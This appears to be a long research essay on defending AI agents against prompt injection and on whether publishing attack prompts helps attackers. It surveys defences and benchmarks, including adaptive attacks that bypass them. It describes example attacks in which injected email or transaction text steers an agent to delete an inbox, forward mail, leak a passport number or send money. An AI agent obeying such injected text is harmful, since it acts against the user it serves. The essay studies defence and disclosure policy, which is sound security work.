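Developers can make prompt injection much less likely to succeed and can make some kinds of damage impossible. But nobody has built a general-purpose agent that reliably ignores every injected instruction. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes Google's defences as continuous work, because new attacks keep appearing.

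Some defences make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction. Others use ordinary software to limit the consequences when it does.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources of text more authority than others. In the ranking that OpenAI researchers named the instruction hierarchy in 2024, the developer's system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text returned by tools. The model is trained on examples in which these sources conflict. For instance, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to delete the inbox. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and leaving the inbox alone.

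Google does related work, which it calls model hardening, on Gemini. It collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates many variations of each as training material. Gavish reports that this has reduced successful attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no success rates.

Training a model to resist prompt injection protects every product that uses it, and users don't have to do anything. But the protection isn't guaranteed, because the model still receives a single sequence of text and has to infer which words to act on. Training can also be expensive to maintain. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that developers must repeat it as models change, and that a company using someone else's commercial model usually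 has no access to its weights.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, using 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, and found that more capable models were not automatically more resistant to prompt injection. Models rarely refused an injected instruction openly, so users may never learn that their agent encountered one. The most effective single defence was strengthening the agent's written instructions, which requires no retraining but reduced some models' usefulness more than others'.

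### Screening what goes in and what comes out

A second model, called a classifier, can check text for injected instructions before the agent acts on it. It sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model in September, describes classifiers at two points. Probes inspect what tools return before the model acts on it. In auto mode, another classifier examines the model's proposed tool calls and blocks dangerous ones.

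An attack then has to get past both classifiers. If each missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1% would get through. But their errors may well be related, because a request that looks like normal office work could get past the first classifier, which checks the text, and also the second, which checks the action.

Classifiers also flag some harmless text by mistake. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 emails and documents a week, one of which contains an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would probably catch the attack, but it would also raise about 20 false alarms. If the software blocks every flagged item, the user loses about 20 harmless ones. If it asks the user about each flagged item, the user may stop paying attention.

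A detector's training data also matters. *INFUSE* found that classifiers built to keep chat conversations safe did poorly at spotting instructions placed in an agent's environment. This supports Willison's earlier warning about detectors trained on jailbreaks.

### Asking a person and limiting permissions

Google counts user confirmation among its deterministic defences, which follow fixed rules. Other defences of this kind remove unsafe web addresses or restrict which tools an agent can use one after another. Google can change these rules through a configuration update, which is faster than retraining a model.

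A confirmation step ensures that users are asked before an action is taken, but they can still approve a harmful one without noticing. Good figures on how often users catch harmful actions are hard to find. Anthropic's September tests, for example, measured automatic safeguards, not users' decisions.

Least privilege is the practice of giving a program only the access its job requires. Willison's trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two are ways of deciding which permissions to withhold. Withholding a permission gives a strong guarantee, but only against harms that require that permission.

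Permissions are hardest to set for coding agents, because one shell can run almost any command. Kashyap and colleagues therefore put their controls in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file, start a program or connect to another computer. Their software records the user's task and compares it with what the agent's programs try to do. If an operation doesn't fit the task, the software stops the program responsible and tells the agent, which can try another way to finish. It ends the session only if this keeps happening.

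The tests used four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7. The software blocked between 61% and 100% of attacks depending on the model, with an average of 74%, and the agents kept about 97 to 98% of their usefulness. Developers can add this defence to an existing agent. However, the attacks in these tests ran on the agent's own computer. At the kernel level, a payment to the wrong account through an approved banking service could be indistinguishable from a normal one.

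Poireault reports that Fogel, the OWASP contributor, wants companies to put more effort into containing successful attacks. He recommends monitoring that works as fast as the agents do, automatic ways to stop them, and credentials that expire quickly. These measures may act too late to prevent the theft of the first file, but they can limit how much an attacker takes.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

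Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL in 2025. Under this design, hostile text may still fool the model that reads it, but that model cannot choose the agent's actions.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice in the latest email from their builder. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the request and the email and decides what to do. CaMeL divides this work between two models and a program called an interpreter, which runs code line by line.

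The first model sees the user's request but never the text of the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the builder's latest email, find the amount and account number in it, and make the payment. The interpreter runs the first step and passes the email to the second model, which has no tools and can only return the amount and account number.

The interpreter also records where each value came from. Before it makes the payment, it checks a security policy that sets out which data each tool may use. The policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has saved. An account number that appears only in an email would fail this check, so the interpreter would stop and ask the user.

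If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, CaMeL won't do so, because the plan has no forwarding step and the model that reads the email can't add one. CaMeL can therefore rule out attacks that depend on adding an unplanned action. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the instruction makes no difference.

CaMeL is less certain to stop an attack that changes the data in a planned action. Hostile text could still make the second model return the wrong account number, or the invoice could be a forgery. Protection then depends on the policy, and sometimes on the user's answer. A model could also write a false summary, which the policy would not block because no tool call is involved. CaMeL's guarantee covers only harms that the policy forbids, and it holds only if the interpreter works correctly.

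He et al. compared CaMeL with their own defence, *AttriGuard*. In tests with fixed attacks, CaMeL stopped every attack, but it reduced the agents' usefulness by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens, which makes an agent slower and more expensive. They attribute the lost usefulness to CaMeL planning without seeing the environment. For example, if a user asks an agent to install a program by following its README, the planning model can't list the steps because it isn't allowed to read the file.

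Developers also have to rebuild much of their software to use CaMeL. Kashyap and colleagues explain that its interpreter replaces the normal way an agent calls tools, so a company can't simply add it to an existing product. Someone also has to write policies for each tool. This work may be worthwhile for a bank whose assistant does the same few jobs every day, but CaMeL is much less suited to an assistant that has to handle unpredictable requests.

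Researchers have since extended the idea to teams of agents, where one agent can pass hostile text to another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports an October 2026 study by James Peters-Gill and colleagues in which no attack succeeded on a test set for such teams. On a separate set of tasks, the teams' completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of teams whose agents each had their own safeguards.

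*AttriGuard* aims to keep the agent more flexible by letting it read before it plans. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the defence runs that step again with the commands in outside text weakened. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the defence blocks it, because it was probably caused by the outside text rather than the user's request. In the fixed tests this stopped every attack, reduced usefulness by about 3% and doubled the number of tokens. Unlike CaMeL, it offers no proof that an unplanned action can't happen.

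### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Most of these percentages come from test sets such as AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated services including email, banking and travel. Each attack test pairs a user task with an injected task. For example, the user might ask how much they spent last month, while one of their transactions contains an instruction to send money to a stranger.

After the agent finishes, a program checks what happened in the simulated bank. *AutoPI* (2026) explains that such programs usually look at the tool calls or at the final state of the environment. In this example, the program would check whether the agent gave the right total and whether any money reached the stranger. AgentDojo reports three scores:

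- Usefulness is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker.
- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the attacker's task.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks when it is not under attack. In 200 attack tests, it completes the user's task safely in 140 and carries out the attacker's task in 10. Its usefulness under attack is 70% and the attack success rate is 5%. In the other 50 tests, the agent completed neither task, perhaps because it stopped work when it saw something suspicious. An agent that refused to do anything would have an attack success rate of zero, so developers need to report all three scores.

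An average can also hide the attacks that matter most. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, recommends looking at results for individual tasks. An overall attack success rate of 5% might mean that attacks occasionally succeed on every task, or that they always succeed on one task in 20, such as changing a password.

AgentDojo also has no tasks that require the agent to take instructions from what it reads, a gap that Wang and colleagues found in existing benchmarks.

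### Fixed and adaptive attacks

*AutoPI* points out that early test sets contained a few handwritten injections, and that most published success rates still come from fixed collections of this kind. A defence may do well on such a collection because its developers had those injections in mind. An adaptive attack, which changes to suit the defence, is a harder test.

Defences have often performed far worse against adaptive attacks than in their original tests. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the attack success rates originally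 reported for most were close to zero.

These results are strong evidence that a defence shouldn't be trusted just because it did well on a fixed test. They are weaker evidence of how often ordinary criminals would succeed, because the researchers had time, expertise and many attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* also didn't test CaMeL, whose main protection doesn't depend on how a model responds to an attacker's wording.

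Later defences have done better, but they still look weaker against an attacker who adapts. In a test by He and colleagues, who designed *AttriGuard*, an adaptive attacker had full knowledge of each defence and many tries. When the agent used Gemini 2.5, the attacker's success rate against *AttriGuard* rose from zero to 6.6%, while the rates against the other defences ranged from 29.5% to 82%. A team that did not design *AttriGuard* might find better attacks.

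### System cards in 2026

AI companies publish some of their own prompt injection results in system cards. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what the main companies had released and found the results too different to rank. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 gave one score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to other services, but did not show how the score changed with repeated attempts. Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models contained no injection benchmark. Without a score, outsiders can't check how well a company's models resist injection, though a missing score doesn't mean the models are weak.

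Anthropic published far more. The results below are for Claude Fable 5.1. In the coding, computer-use and browser tests, the percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, supplied the attacks for every test except the browser one.

| Test | Type of attack | Attempts | Without injection probes | With safeguards |
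|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed, from public competitions | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Adapted on earlier Claude models | 200 per scenario | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Adapted with longer training | 200 per scenario | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Using a computer's screen | Adapted to the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
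| Browser | Fixed, developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The general benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. In the largest competition, people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents, and Gray Swan found that no model was immune. On the benchmark, Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate. The best result from another company was 9.2% after 15 attempts, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks designed for a particular model usually work better on it.

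In the coding tests, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker, so a low rate does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models before testing it against the new ones. Gray Swan then made a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

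These results also depend on a classifier that Anthropic uses to guard against a different danger, help with hacking. When it detects a possible case, it sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, it redirected about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging for the new model, but the older model still handles some of users' requests. The requests that Fable 5.1 kept may also have been easier to resist, since the classifier had already removed those that looked most like hacking.

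Anthropic considers the stronger coding test a stress test whose conditions unusually favour the attacker, because real attackers normally don't know exactly how a victim has set up an agent and are easier to notice when they try repeatedly. Both points are fair, but an attacker can subscribe to a widely used product and practise on their own copy, as researchers do, so the victim may see only the final attempt.

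The browser result of zero also calls for caution, because the attacks had worked on an older model and nobody adapted them to the new safeguards. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet, zero failures would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which Shade attacked another model in 85 recorded agent sessions. According to the report, Shade had trained against Claude models, so the results may not be a fair comparison. A fairer method would change one thing at a time while letting the attacks adapt. Salbego (2026) proposes such a method in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, based on an October 2026 study of 14 models.

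### What has improved since 2025

Anthropic's models have become more resistant to prompt injection over the past year, and the software safeguards around them have improved at least as much. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6% for the same model, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

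Some of the clearest progress has been in agents that operate a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 tries succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of test scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. After the same number of tries, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, or about 14%. The difference is large, though the attackers may not have been identical. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a more restricted coding test, which suggests that the setting can matter as much as the model.

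New attacks can undo some of the apparent progress. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's general benchmark in July was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September card gives a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark, but those results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and some requests were by then going to an older model.

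Later models don't always improve on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, since resisting instructions injected by a third party is a different ability from refusing a harmful user. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has since released, also covers prompt injection.

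### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker who fails once can often try again. The earlier calculation for leaks from a team of company agents has a general form. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

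1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If a better defence lowers the rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.10

That is a real improvement, but an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts would again have about a 63% chance of success. A defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work mainly forces the attacker to make about ten times as many.

Real attempts are not independent, however, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that half of all agents fall for an attack 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen agent has only about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because half the agents resist every attempt.

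Repeated attempts made prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to succeed, but less than they would have if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

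An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees how its target responded and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. A test limited to that turn would miss any gains the attacker makes by adapting.

When an attacker sends one email to 1,000 people, every attempt uses the same text and many may reach the same model, so the attack may work on hundreds of people or on none. Compared with independent attempts at the same average success rate, this makes it less likely that anyone is harmed, but more people are harmed when the attack works. A vendor that notices the email can also block the remaining copies before they do any damage.

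A safeguard also helps less against an attacker who can try many times. In the stronger coding test, Anthropic's probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But with 200 tries per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

### What "fixed" can mean

A vendor might announce that it has fixed a prompt injection, such as the earlier example of the stranger's email asking for a passport number, after doing any of three very different things: blocking one prompt, changing what the product can do, or solving the underlying problem.

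The vendor could fix that prompt by blocking the stranger's exact words. Google's rule-based defences allow quick "point fixes" like this, such as removing text that matches a known pattern. This can stop an attack that is already spreading, but another wording may still work. Training the model on variations makes the fix broader but doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every version.

A vendor could instead change the product's permissions so that the assistant can send mail only to people the user has approved. If ordinary software enforces this rule, the stranger can't get the assistant to email them the passport number, however they word their message. Most of the fixes on Willison's list of data thefts worked this way, by closing a route for sending data out. Each such fix covers only one route in one product. Another company's assistant may still be able to send mail to anyone,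 and the repaired assistant may still accept a false account number in an invoice.

To fix the underlying flaw, developers would need a model that can use the information in untrusted text without ever giving that text authority the user did not intend. No vendor has such a model. CaMeL prevents hostile text from adding steps to a plan, but the model that reads the text can still be fooled, and in many tasks the agent can't plan every step in advance.

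The dispute over publication often depends on whether people mean the underlying flaw or a specific attack. Those who oppose publishing attacks because nobody can fix the flaw usually mean the underlying one, while a vendor that announces a fix has usually blocked a prompt or changed a product. Both can be true in the same case. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak by the time the details became public, so the published attack no longer worked on Copilot, but Copilot still used a language model to read email from strangers.

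## Does publishing attacks help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing an attack can help criminals copy it, help vendors block it and persuade customers not to connect a product to their email. Which effect is largest depends on who already knew about the attack, who can use it and whether anyone can stop it. There is little direct evidence for prompt injection, so both sides of the debate rely on comparisons with older security problems.

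### A framework for weighing publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Some critics published similar models of their own. They argued, also borrowing from computer security, that malicious users could easily build one anyway and that defenders needed something to study.

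Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that these borrowed arguments would always suit AI. They asked whether publishing a piece of research would, on balance, increase or reduce the harm people deliberately do with it. Their framework has many parts, but most of it comes down to four questions:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other?
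- Could they apply it, or would they need skills and resources they don't have?
- Does an effective defence exist, or is the weakness part of how the system basically works?
- How hard would it be to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, and the vendor can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out as an automatic update. The case for publishing a flaw in physical locks is much weaker. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and each building would have had to change its locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

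Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If that excuse were valid, everyone who maintains a public library of attack prompts could justify theirs by pointing to the other libraries.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, because AI misuse often exploits habits that society can't easily change. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice.

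In that example AI is the attacker's tool, whereas in prompt injection it is the target, so the conclusion may not apply to prompt injection. The reason behind it still partly applies, because a model's tendency to follow instructions is useful, just as recognising a voice is, and developers can't simply remove it.

The framework considers only security, not other benefits of publishing such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of companies. A finding that publishing helps attackers more than defenders would therefore not settle whether to publish.

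### Applying it to prompt injection

The basic idea of prompt injection has been public since 2022, and skilled attackers can find working attacks themselves. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, wrote in *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026) that his team had compromised every AI system it had examined, each within hours. But some attacks are harder to discover. EchoLeak had to get past several of Microsoft's protections in turn, so its details would have been new even to many competent attackers.

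The people who gain most from a publication are those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what the researcher publishes. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack that only 50 of them could discover alone. Publishing a written explanation might enable 200 more to rebuild it, while publishing a working copy instead might enable 750 more to use it. These figures are invented, but the difference should be large whenever an attack is hard to build and easy to run.

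Prompt injection often fits that description, because a payload is usually ordinary text that anyone can paste. Shevlane and Dafoe call a similar situation in software the "script kiddie" case, after novices who run attack programs they don't understand. But the novice still has to get the payload in front of an agent with useful permissions and arrange to receive whatever the agent sends. The payload's wording may also depend on one product's tools or one model's behavior, and fail elsewhere.

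Whether an effective defence exists depends on what the publication reveals. The underlying flaw still has no complete fix, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". But a vendor can often block the particular route an attack uses.

Once a vendor has a fix, distributing it can be much easier than replacing physical locks. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, which protected every customer at once. But people who run agents on their own computers have to update them, and a company that built its own assistant may have to find and fix the same vulnerability itself.

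Under this framework, then, whether publishing helps attackers more than defenders depends on the attack. Details of a route the vendor has already closed give attackers little they can use directly. A general-purpose payload that works on many companies' agents is more dangerous to publish, because novices can use it immediately and no single vendor can protect everyone.

### Cox's argument for keeping prompts private

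On 24 November 2025 Disesdi Susanna Cox, an AI security researcher, published *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*. A red team is a group of specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often for a client. OPSEC, short for operational security, means keeping useful information from an adversary. Cox objected to red teams that put libraries of attack prompts on the open internet. Daniel Miessler, who also works in AI security, replied on the same day. His reply, *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (2025), quotes her article at length, and in those passages her argument has three premises:

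1. Nobody can patch the flaw that these attacks exploit.
2. Blocking one prompt, or even 50,000, leaves a nearly infinite number of variations that may still work.
3. A published prompt gives attackers a starting point for finding those variations.

Cox concludes that publishing successful attacks makes nobody safer, and that a red team endangers every client it has ever had by publishing a library of its test prompts.

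Her first premise is right about the underlying flaw. Miessler replies that partial defences are still worth having, and that defenders build better ones when they understand how attacks work. He is right that even a 50 to 90% reduction in risk is significant, but a persistent attacker can erode it through repeated attempts.

His reply shows why defenders need information about attacks, but it doesn't show that the public needs the payloads. A developer can learn from a plain description that an assistant should not load images from addresses it has written itself. People who build detectors have a better case for needing the wording, since the search of 1.2 billion web addresses relied on phrases from published attacks. But researchers could give them the wording privately.

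Cox's second premise appears to come from *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025), which argues that testing a neural network against every possible input is infeasible. The paper is about inputs designed to make neural networks give wrong results, not prompt injection specifically, but the same difficulty applies to a model that accepts any text.

Whether rewording a payload helps an attacker depends on the defence. It can get the payload past a list of forbidden phrases, but not past a permission check in ordinary software. Cox's premise therefore supports her case against blocking prompts one by one, but it doesn't show that learning about a successful attack is useless, because a vendor may respond by removing the permission the attack relied on.

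Miessler responds to the third premise by arguing that serious attackers do not need red teams to teach them. He writes that they have long known how to combine and vary prompts automatically, and that he can now get an AI model to build a system for doing so with a single request. This is a good answer for experts, but a novice may not know which prompts are worth varying or recognise a partial success, and a tested example would save them much of that work.

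Miessler also disputes Cox's description of the profession. He says the red teamers he knows are careful not to publish prompts that worked on real customers, though they may share the general technique. If that is typical, he and Cox agree about the most sensitive material. But this practice doesn't fully address her concern about clients. Many companies build on the same few models, so a prompt that a red team developed on its own test system might also work on a client's product.

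Libert and Henselmans (2026) offer a different reason for restraint in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*. They studied prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and found that widely shared prompts can end up in training data and distort the results. In their tests, this made models fail more often on those particular prompts. The study concerns jailbreaking more than injection, but any published set of injections could lose its value as a test in a similar way. A developer might train on it, deliberately or by accident, and then get a score that is a poor measure of how well the model resists new attacks.

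### Why a flaw without a patch also calls for warnings

Seven months earlier, Bargury had started from Cox's first premise and reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025), he criticised vendors for asking researchers to report successful injections privately, as if each were an ordinary bug. The vendor blocks the reported prompt and calls the problem fixed. Another working prompt then appears, often on the same day, while customers believe they are protected.

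Bargury regards prompt injection as the result of a design choice. The more an agent can do for its user, the more an attacker can do by taking control of it. Vendors choose how much of this risk to accept, but their customers bear it. Keeping successful attacks secret hides the risk from those customers.

The lack of a patch supports both his argument and Cox's. Security professionals already accept secrecy about zero-days, which RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines as vulnerabilities with no publicly released patch or fix. Miessler thinks the best version of Cox's argument would treat injection prompts as zero-days. He calls the comparison nearly decent but rejects it for the same reasons he rejects her premises.

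The comparison has another problem. A researcher who keeps a zero-day secret normally expects the vendor to release a patch, after which publication does much less harm. If the vendor can't fix the underlying flaw, there is no patch to wait for. Permanent secrecy would leave customers unaware that they are exposed, but publishing a working payload would let more people attack them.

Customers can protect themselves by disconnecting an assistant from their mailbox, turning off its automatic mode or choosing another product. To do this, they need to know what the assistant could read, what it could do and what went wrong, but not the attacker's exact words. The lack of a patch is therefore a reason both to withhold the payload and to publish a warning. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that the unpatchable bugs often found in AI systems change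 the priorities for disclosure.

Bargury accepts part of this division. He wants disclosures to concern an agent's architecture, meaning how its parts and permissions fit together, rather than a specific prompt. But he thinks organisations need "visceral examples" before they will take the risk seriously. A vendor can dismiss a general warning as theoretical more easily than a recording of its own assistant giving away a file.

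Cox's own work shows why researchers may feel they have to publish. The November 2025 paper by Cox and Bunzel included a general method for testing AI systems, which she later described as "also an adversarial tool". In *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, Cox (2026) writes that she privately warned the heads of AI security companies for more than a year, that they ignored her, and that she saw publication as her only option. This doesn't directly contradict her objection to publishing prompt libraries, since what she published was a method. But a method for producing new attacks could be more useful to a skilled attacker than any one prompt.

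Adnan Khan had a similar experience with Cline, whose maintainers removed the vulnerable assistant only after he published. Private reporting protects users only if someone acts on the reports.

### The comparison with malware

Bargury suggests treating prompt injections like malware. An operating system that can run any program can also run a harmful one, so nobody reports each new piece of malware to Microsoft or Apple as a separate flaw. Instead, security teams publicly share its hash as soon as possible.

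A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Security software can use it to recognise exact copies of the file, but a criminal can't turn it back into a working program. So the malware comparison supports sharing a means of recognising attacks, which is very different from posting a library of payloads.

Hashes would do little against prompt injection. Changing a single letter changes the hash, and an attacker can reword a whole sentence in seconds. Malware authors also alter their files to avoid detection, and Bargury points out that nobody considers malware fixed once a hash is on a blocklist, but rewording text takes even less effort. A useful detector has to recognise what an injection means, so its developers need examples close to the original text, which is also what an attacker would want to copy.

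Even information meant purely for defence can help attackers. In early 2021 the security company Bitdefender released a free tool for unlocking company files that DarkSide, a criminal group, was holding for ransom. Kenna Security's *How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public* recounts how the release prompted the group to find and fix the mistake in its malware that the tool relied on. The tool then stopped working for new victims, some of whom, in Kenna Security's view, might have been helped if Bitdefender had kept quiet. But earlier victims might then never have heard of the tool.

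Knowledge that is useful to one side can also help the other, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "transferability". Their example is Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When the researchers used the detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of an injection detector could similarly test payloads privately and send only those it missed. A company might therefore have good reason to publish a detector's results but keep the detector private.

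### What happened when people released exploit code

Miessler thinks Cox is repeating an old objection to Metasploit, a toolkit for launching ready-made attacks on software flaws. Security professionals have argued for decades about whether to publish such attack programs, called exploits. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's simulated attacks on clients, describes both camps. Some say public tools make attacks easier and speed up the harm. Others say defenders need the same tools, and capable adversaries will work out the methods anyway. Fussell has generally favoured sharing among professionals, provided they consider who else can see what they share.

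Miessler says his own research on the question gave mixed results but favoured defenders overall. He had an AI system use more than 64 agents to examine the arguments for each side. This method may be a good way to find weak arguments, but it doesn't measure what attackers did after a release.

However, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), a large study of actual attacks, suggests that releasing exploit code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders. It examined software flaws published between 2017 and 2020, using data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations also took longer to fix these flaws, an average of 63 days compared with 53 for others, although supporters of early release expect it to make defenders move faster. Detection signatures, the patterns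 that security software uses to recognise attacks, also arrived later.

Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with published exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, and the attacks reached six times as many organisations.

Of all the flaws in the study, 6.5% had public exploit code, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3 ÷ 6.5), compared with about 2.6% of the rest (2.4 ÷ 93.5).

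Publication does not explain the whole gap. Researchers and criminals are both drawn to flaws that are easy to exploit, do serious damage, and affect popular software, so many of the flaws with public code would have attracted attacks anyway. In some cases, researchers may have written the code because attacks had already started. The finding about early release is more informative because it concerns when the attacks began. However, flaws that researchers expose before a patch may also differ from the rest.

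Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* adds a caveat about an earlier study in the same series. Publishing exploit code may help security companies write signatures and so detect attacks they would otherwise have missed. Attacks would then appear to increase even if only detection had improved. This is a serious possibility for any count of observed attacks, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 98 days, because signatures arrived later for flaws with early exploits.

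According to the security company Duo, the earlier study found that early exploit code gave attackers a 47-day head start. But over the 15 months the study covered, attackers had the advantage for nine months and defenders for six.

According to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, about two-thirds of the exploitation observed in companies involved no known public exploit, partly because some attacks, such as SQL injection, often don't require any code. Most of the exploits that researchers published showed no sign of use by attackers. Releasing an exploit therefore often has no visible effect, but it may have a very large one in a minority of cases.

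In December 2025 attackers used public demonstration code for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 opens SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* with this case, but he favours publication. He accepts that novices will run code they don't understand. But he considers a sophisticated attacker with a secret exploit more dangerous, because defenders can't test their protections against it. He argues that when the code is public, defenders can have an AI model write detection rules within seconds.

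McKee's comparison assumes that the sophisticated attacker already has the exploit, in which case publication helps defenders catch up. If no attacker has it yet, publication creates a new risk. A researcher deciding whether to publish often can't tell whether attackers already have the exploit.

The balance may also have changed since the Cyentia study. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* cites figures from the security company Mandiant on the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first observed exploitation. That time fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023, and by 2025 exploitation began, on average, about seven days before disclosure. Publication can't cause attacks that have already begun, though it can still bring in more attackers. The head starts measured in 2017–2020 may therefore no longer reflect current conditions, while the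 figures on how widely attackers use public code may be less outdated.

### Where exploit code is a poor comparison

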